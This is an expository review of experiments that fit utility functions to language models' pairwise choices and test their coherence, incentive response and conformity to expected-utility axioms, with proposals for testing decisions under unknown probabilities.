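Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 outcomes, each described in one line, such as a 10 percent fall in global poverty or receiving a pet parrot. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and in both orders. They treated the share of answers in favour of an outcome as the probability that the model prefers it to the other.

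To turn these probabilities into utilities, they used a method named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. The utility of an outcome *x* varies from one answer to the next, following a normal distribution with mean *μₓ* and variance *vₓ*. The model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment, so

$$P(x \text{ over } y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{v_x+v_y}}.$$

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. Suppose the mean utilities are 1 for a kayak, 0.4 for a parrot and −0.2 for ten dollars, each with a variance of 0.18. The model should then pick the kayak over the parrot 84 percent of the time, and the parrot over the ten dollars equally often. It should pick the kayak over the ten dollars 98 percent of the time.

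That last prediction can fail, which makes this kind of utility function more informative than the one Dewey can build for any agent. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, but the researchers estimate only two numbers for each outcome. They ask the model about some pairs, fit the utilities, and check whether the utilities predict its answers on pairs they left out.

### More capable models, more coherent answers

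Mazeika and colleagues tested 18 open-weight and 5 proprietary models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured capability by the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The fitted utilities predicted the answers of more capable models more accurately, and those models also had fewer preference cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent expected from random answers.

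A good fit to pairwise choices isn't enough to show that a model maximises *expected* utility. The gap between two fitted utilities reflects how consistently the model picks one outcome over the other, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derive the gap from choices between lotteries, so the two scales may differ. If they agree, a fair toss between the kayak and the ten dollars has utility 0.4, and the model should pick it over the parrot half the time. An agent that ranked lotteries by their worst outcome would value the toss at −0.2.

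Mazeika and colleagues compared the utility of each lottery, fitted from the model's choices, with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The average difference, or error, was smaller in more capable models. The same was true of *implicit* lotteries, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, where the model had to judge how likely each candidate was. For these lotteries, the correlation between the error and the MMLU score was about −0.68. More capable models were therefore closer to expected utility, but their errors could still be large.

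The researchers also asked open questions, such as which museum painting the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time, so the utilities also predicted answers to a different kind of question, though with many exceptions.

How researchers handle the order of the options affects all these results. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference, because averaging the two orders makes the utilities fit better. But averaging would also improve the fit if the models merely favoured one letter, because it cancels that bias. A model that answers "A" in both orders might also be unable to compare the outcomes. Slightly improving one outcome would help to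 tell indifference from incomparability, as it did with people.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), of the MINT research group, took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and added three worse and three better versions of each, changing only one property. For example, "a human is happy for ten minutes" became a scale from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense happiness of that person's life.

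When the models compared two versions from the same scale, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time on average. They also compared every version with a fixed alternative, such as saving one alligator from death. A coherent model should pick a more intense happiness over the alligator at least as often as it picks a less intense one. On average, the models did so only 59.5 percent of the time.

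GLM-4.5 Hybrid, for instance, became less likely to choose the human's happiness at two of the six steps up the scale. If a model prefers intense happiness to mild happiness, mild happiness to the alligator, and the alligator to intense happiness, its preferences form a cycle. A drop from 80 to 70 percent would not produce a cycle, because the model would still choose either level of happiness over the alligator more often than not. But the drop would be hard to reconcile with utilities that put the more intense happiness clearly higher.

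Some drops may be due to chance. The researchers asked GLM-4.5 Hybrid each question 20 times. If a model's true chance of picking the happiness were 50 percent at two neighbouring steps, the rate observed in 20 answers at each step would still drop from the first to the second about 44 percent of the time. So the 59.5 percent probably understates how coherent the models are.

Even so, the test is harder than Mazeika and colleagues' test for cycles. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 will often differ greatly in value, so a model can rank, for example, a kayak, a promotion and an asteroid impact with little risk of contradicting itself. Inconsistency is more likely when the outcomes are close in value.

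Model size didn't explain the scores well. GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent at best, below the 74.3 percent of the much smaller GPT-5.4 Mini. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 percent. GLM-4.5 Base, which had received only the first stage of training, scored 10.1 percent, while the fully trained GLM-4.5 Hybrid scored 79.5 percent. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that a base model can adopt many different characters and that later training selects among them. If so, much of the coherence comes from that later training. Letting models reason before answering also generally raised their scores.

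### Offering a model what it prefers

Some of the fitted utilities are disturbing. In Mazeika and colleagues' analysis, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. This matters more if such utilities affect anything besides answers to questions about preferences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first used the Thurstone method to fit utilities in four areas: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and adopting different policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4 percent accuracy on average, and at least 88.9 percent for every model in every area.

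The researchers then gave each model a writing task: an essay, a summary of a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure, or a translation from Chinese. They told the model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its text won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other, with everything else kept the same. Three other language models, which weren't shown the prize, chose the better text by majority vote.

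| What differed between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked prize or low-ranked prize | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make a strong effort or no such appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize or no prize | 40.5% |

The first result, from 8,400 pairs of texts, is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred prize didn't reliably improve the text in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while an appeal for effort improved it in 25. Larger gaps in utility made no difference. The models wrote no better when the prize was saving a thousand lives than in a competition without a prize. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't change the result.

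An expected-utility maximiser with the fitted utilities would write better for a valuable prize than for none, provided that it could write better and believed its writing affected the outcome. The appeals for effort show that the models could write better. It is less clear whether they believed the sponsor's promise, since a model that didn't believe it at all would write equally well for any prize. The models wrote worse for harmful prizes, which suggests that they take account of the stated consequences. But developers train models to avoid helping with harmful projects, and that training could make them write worse for harmful prizes even if they didn't believe the promise.

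In the experiment, the held-out choices were answers to the same kind of question as the choices used to fit the utilities, so the 94.4 percent accuracy shows only that the utilities predict further answers of that kind. It does not show that the model pursues highly ranked outcomes in other tasks, as an agent with that utility function would.

### What the axiom tests have found

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, reviews tests of whether language models' choices satisfy the conditions for expected utility. Tak and colleagues (2026) tested the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations. Models that reasoned at greater length before answering satisfied the axioms much better. Chadwick and colleagues (2025) showed that violations can be exploited, by constructing bets and sequences of trades that were certain to extract value from models.

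A high score on an undemanding test is weak evidence that a model maximises utility. In 2023 Yiting Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets between two goods, and its average efficiency index exceeded 0.997, higher than people achieved in comparable experiments. But a model that always spent half of its budget on each good would score 1, the maximum. Andrews points out that budgets with more goods would make the test more demanding.

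Subjective expected utility also requires a single prior. Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 60 percent and no rain a probability of 50 percent. If it treats these as fair prices, it will pay 1.10 coins for two tickets of which exactly one will pay 1 coin. Andrews reports that Zhu and Griffiths found systematic inconsistencies in models' probability judgements, and Paleka and colleagues found substantial ones even with extended reasoning. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities don't fully explain their decisions. A model's choices could therefore fit a prior that differs from the one it reports.

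Researchers could test language models' choices directly, as economists have done with people's purchases under uncertainty. Andrews writes that such tests on language models "appear not to exist". He proposes asking a model to divide budgets among payments that depend on which state occurs, then calculating how far its choices are from those of a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser.

His method counts one payment as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a number *e* between 0 and 1. The score is the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. The trader who bought 4 dry tokens and 2 wet ones at prices of 1 and 2, then 5 and 1 at prices of 4 and 5, scores 0.8, because the contradiction depends on 5 being larger than 4, and 0.8 times 5 is only 4. Developers could penalise a model in training according to how far its score falls below 1. Andrews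 warns that a model with a perfect score could still have terrible goals, and that the penalty would discourage caution about unknown odds, even though some people may want that caution.

### Investments with known risks

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models choices between investments, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. The models had to answer with a single letter and could not reason first. For open-weight models, the researchers read the probability of each letter from the network instead of estimating it from repeated answers.

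Every model preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. Transitivity held in at least 95 percent of the relevant triples for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, where it held in 86 percent. But when the researchers added a third investment that was worse than the other two, the odds of choosing one of those two over the other changed. The table converts their index of this effect into the change in odds that would produce it.

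| Model | Transitivity | Index (1 means no effect) | Equivalent change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 1.2 times |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 1.5 times |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 3 times |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 5.6 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 15 times |

A threefold change matters little when a model favours one investment by a hundred to one, but it can reverse a close choice. Position also affected close choices. When offered two identical investments, Claude 4.6 Sonnet almost always picked the same letter.

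Buchanan and Foster also fitted a utility to the choices,

$$V=\mu-\beta(\mu^2+\sigma^2),$$

where *μ* is the expected return, *σ* is the standard deviation and *β* measures risk aversion. All twelve models were risk-averse, with *β* between about 0.003 and 0.011. Between a return of 10 percent with a standard deviation of 30 and a return of 15 percent with a standard deviation of 45, the formula favours the safer investment when *β* is above 0.004. Qwen3 8B, near the bottom of the range, would take the riskier one, and Ministral 3 8B, at the top, the safer one.

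This is weaker evidence for expected utility than it may seem. The researchers tested whether choices were independent of extra options on a menu. None of the choices tested the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries.

A model's utilities also depend on its latest training. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B towards two chosen values of *β*, and its choices matched the targets closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained the same model to agree with a simulated citizens' assembly, and its agreement rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A utility fitted to one version of a model may therefore not apply to the next.

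### Measuring how closely a model follows expected utility

Models, like people, rarely pass an exact test. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, instead measures how strongly an agent's choices respond to expected utility. The probability of choosing act *a* is

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\alpha\,EU(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha\,EU(b)}},$$

where the sum runs over the acts on the menu and *α* is the agent's sensitivity. On a scale from 0 to 1, a trader with equal probabilities gives ice cream an expected utility of 0.5 and newspapers 0.4. With *α* = 0, the trader picks at random. With *α* = 10 the trader picks ice cream 73 percent of the time, and with *α* = 50 more than 99 percent.

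In Helzner's simulations, the data gave a good estimate of *α* but only weakly constrained the agent's beliefs and utilities, because a change in beliefs could offset a change in utilities. Adding choices with known odds can in principle identify the utilities, but at realistic sample sizes it narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1 percent.

Helzner then applied the method to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which decided how to handle insurance claims and chose between bets on urns like Ellsberg's. He varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and found a clear effect on *α* in two of the four combinations of model and task. Because the method assumes subjective expected utility, it can't test whether maximin or another criterion would explain the bets better than expected utility does. Helzner did not study caution about unknown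 odds.

The experiments cover different generations of models.

| Study | Date | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | February 2025 | 23 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| *Incoherent Values?* | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two smaller versions, GLM-4.5, Nemotron 3 Super, two Mistral models, Llama 3.1 8B |
| Zhou and Ackerman | June 2026 | Seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but no leading frontier model |
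| Buchanan and Foster | July 2026 | Twelve models, including GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning |
| Helzner | July 2026 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |

The trend with capability that Mazeika and colleagues found may not continue in newer models, because model size predicted results poorly in the MINT test. Results from models that answered with a single letter may not hold when models can reason, because reasoning improved consistency in both the MINT test and Tak and colleagues' study. The finding that prizes did not improve models' writing is more recent, but Zhou and Ackerman accept that later models could behave differently.

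### Choices under total ignorance

No published experiment appears to have given language models choices that distinguish between maximin, the Hurwicz criterion, minimax regret and insufficient reason when the probabilities are unknown. The closest results come from Ellsberg-style problems, where Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found models averse to unknown odds. As with people, this aversion doesn't show which criterion the models follow.

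Prompts in *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) ask the model to estimate the probability of an event from the evidence and to say whether it knows the costs of a false alarm and of a missed event. The prompt may not give these costs, but the decision depends on them. At a probability of 0.3, acting is worthwhile only if a missed event costs more than 7/3 times as much as a false alarm. Under total ignorance, by contrast, the model would know the costs but have no basis for a probability.

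Two-prize bets would suit such an experiment, because with more prizes the risk aversion that Buchanan and Foster found could be mistaken for a cautious criterion. The states would also have to be unfamiliar. A language model has been trained on a lot of text about the weather, so it could have a prior about the weather on the trader's island. It would have less to go on if the states were the up and down positions of a hidden switch on an invented machine.

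The experimenter could offer a choice between a bet on "up" and a lottery with a known chance of winning, then add a bet on "down" to the menu. Without randomisation, minimax regret favours the lottery at much lower odds of winning once both bets are available. But a language model may change its answer just because the menu is longer. As a control, the experimenter could instead add a bet that never wins. That bet leaves every regret unchanged, so only a larger shift towards the lottery when the bet on "down" is added would be evidence for minimax regret.

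If a model picks "up" half of the time and "down" the other half, the experimenter also has to work out whether it is wavering or deliberately tossing a coin. A fair toss wins with probability ½ wherever the switch is, so a maximin agent that can randomise refuses any lottery with worse odds. Setting the temperature to zero would remove most of the randomness, and the experimenter could offer the coin toss as a separate option.

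The same formal problem can also produce different answers when the words or their order change, as Andrews notes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated across languages, labels and phrasings. But even with a high correlation over many outcomes, close choices could still reverse, and close choices are the ones that separate the criteria. The experimenter would need several stories for each table of payoffs, with the options in every order. A test of insufficient reason that splits a state should also include a control story that adds the same amount of text without splitting any state.

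A model's preference for known odds could also come from its training text, which almost certainly includes Ellsberg's urns and discussions of what most people choose and what a rational person should choose. Changing the colours in the problem wouldn't prevent this, but changing the payoffs might. If the bet with unknown odds always had the better chance of winning, as in Jabarian and Lazarus's experiment, it would be the better choice under every criterion, but a model that had only learned to avoid unknown odds would still reject it.

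Finally, a model's answers about hypothetical bets may not match what it does. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. An experimenter could test this by having a model run a simulated stall for many days, ordering stock before each day's state is known, and separately asking it which rule it would follow. The model might recommend maximin but order stock as if all the states were equally likely. The states would have to be new each day, or the model could learn their frequencies and would no longer be ignorant.
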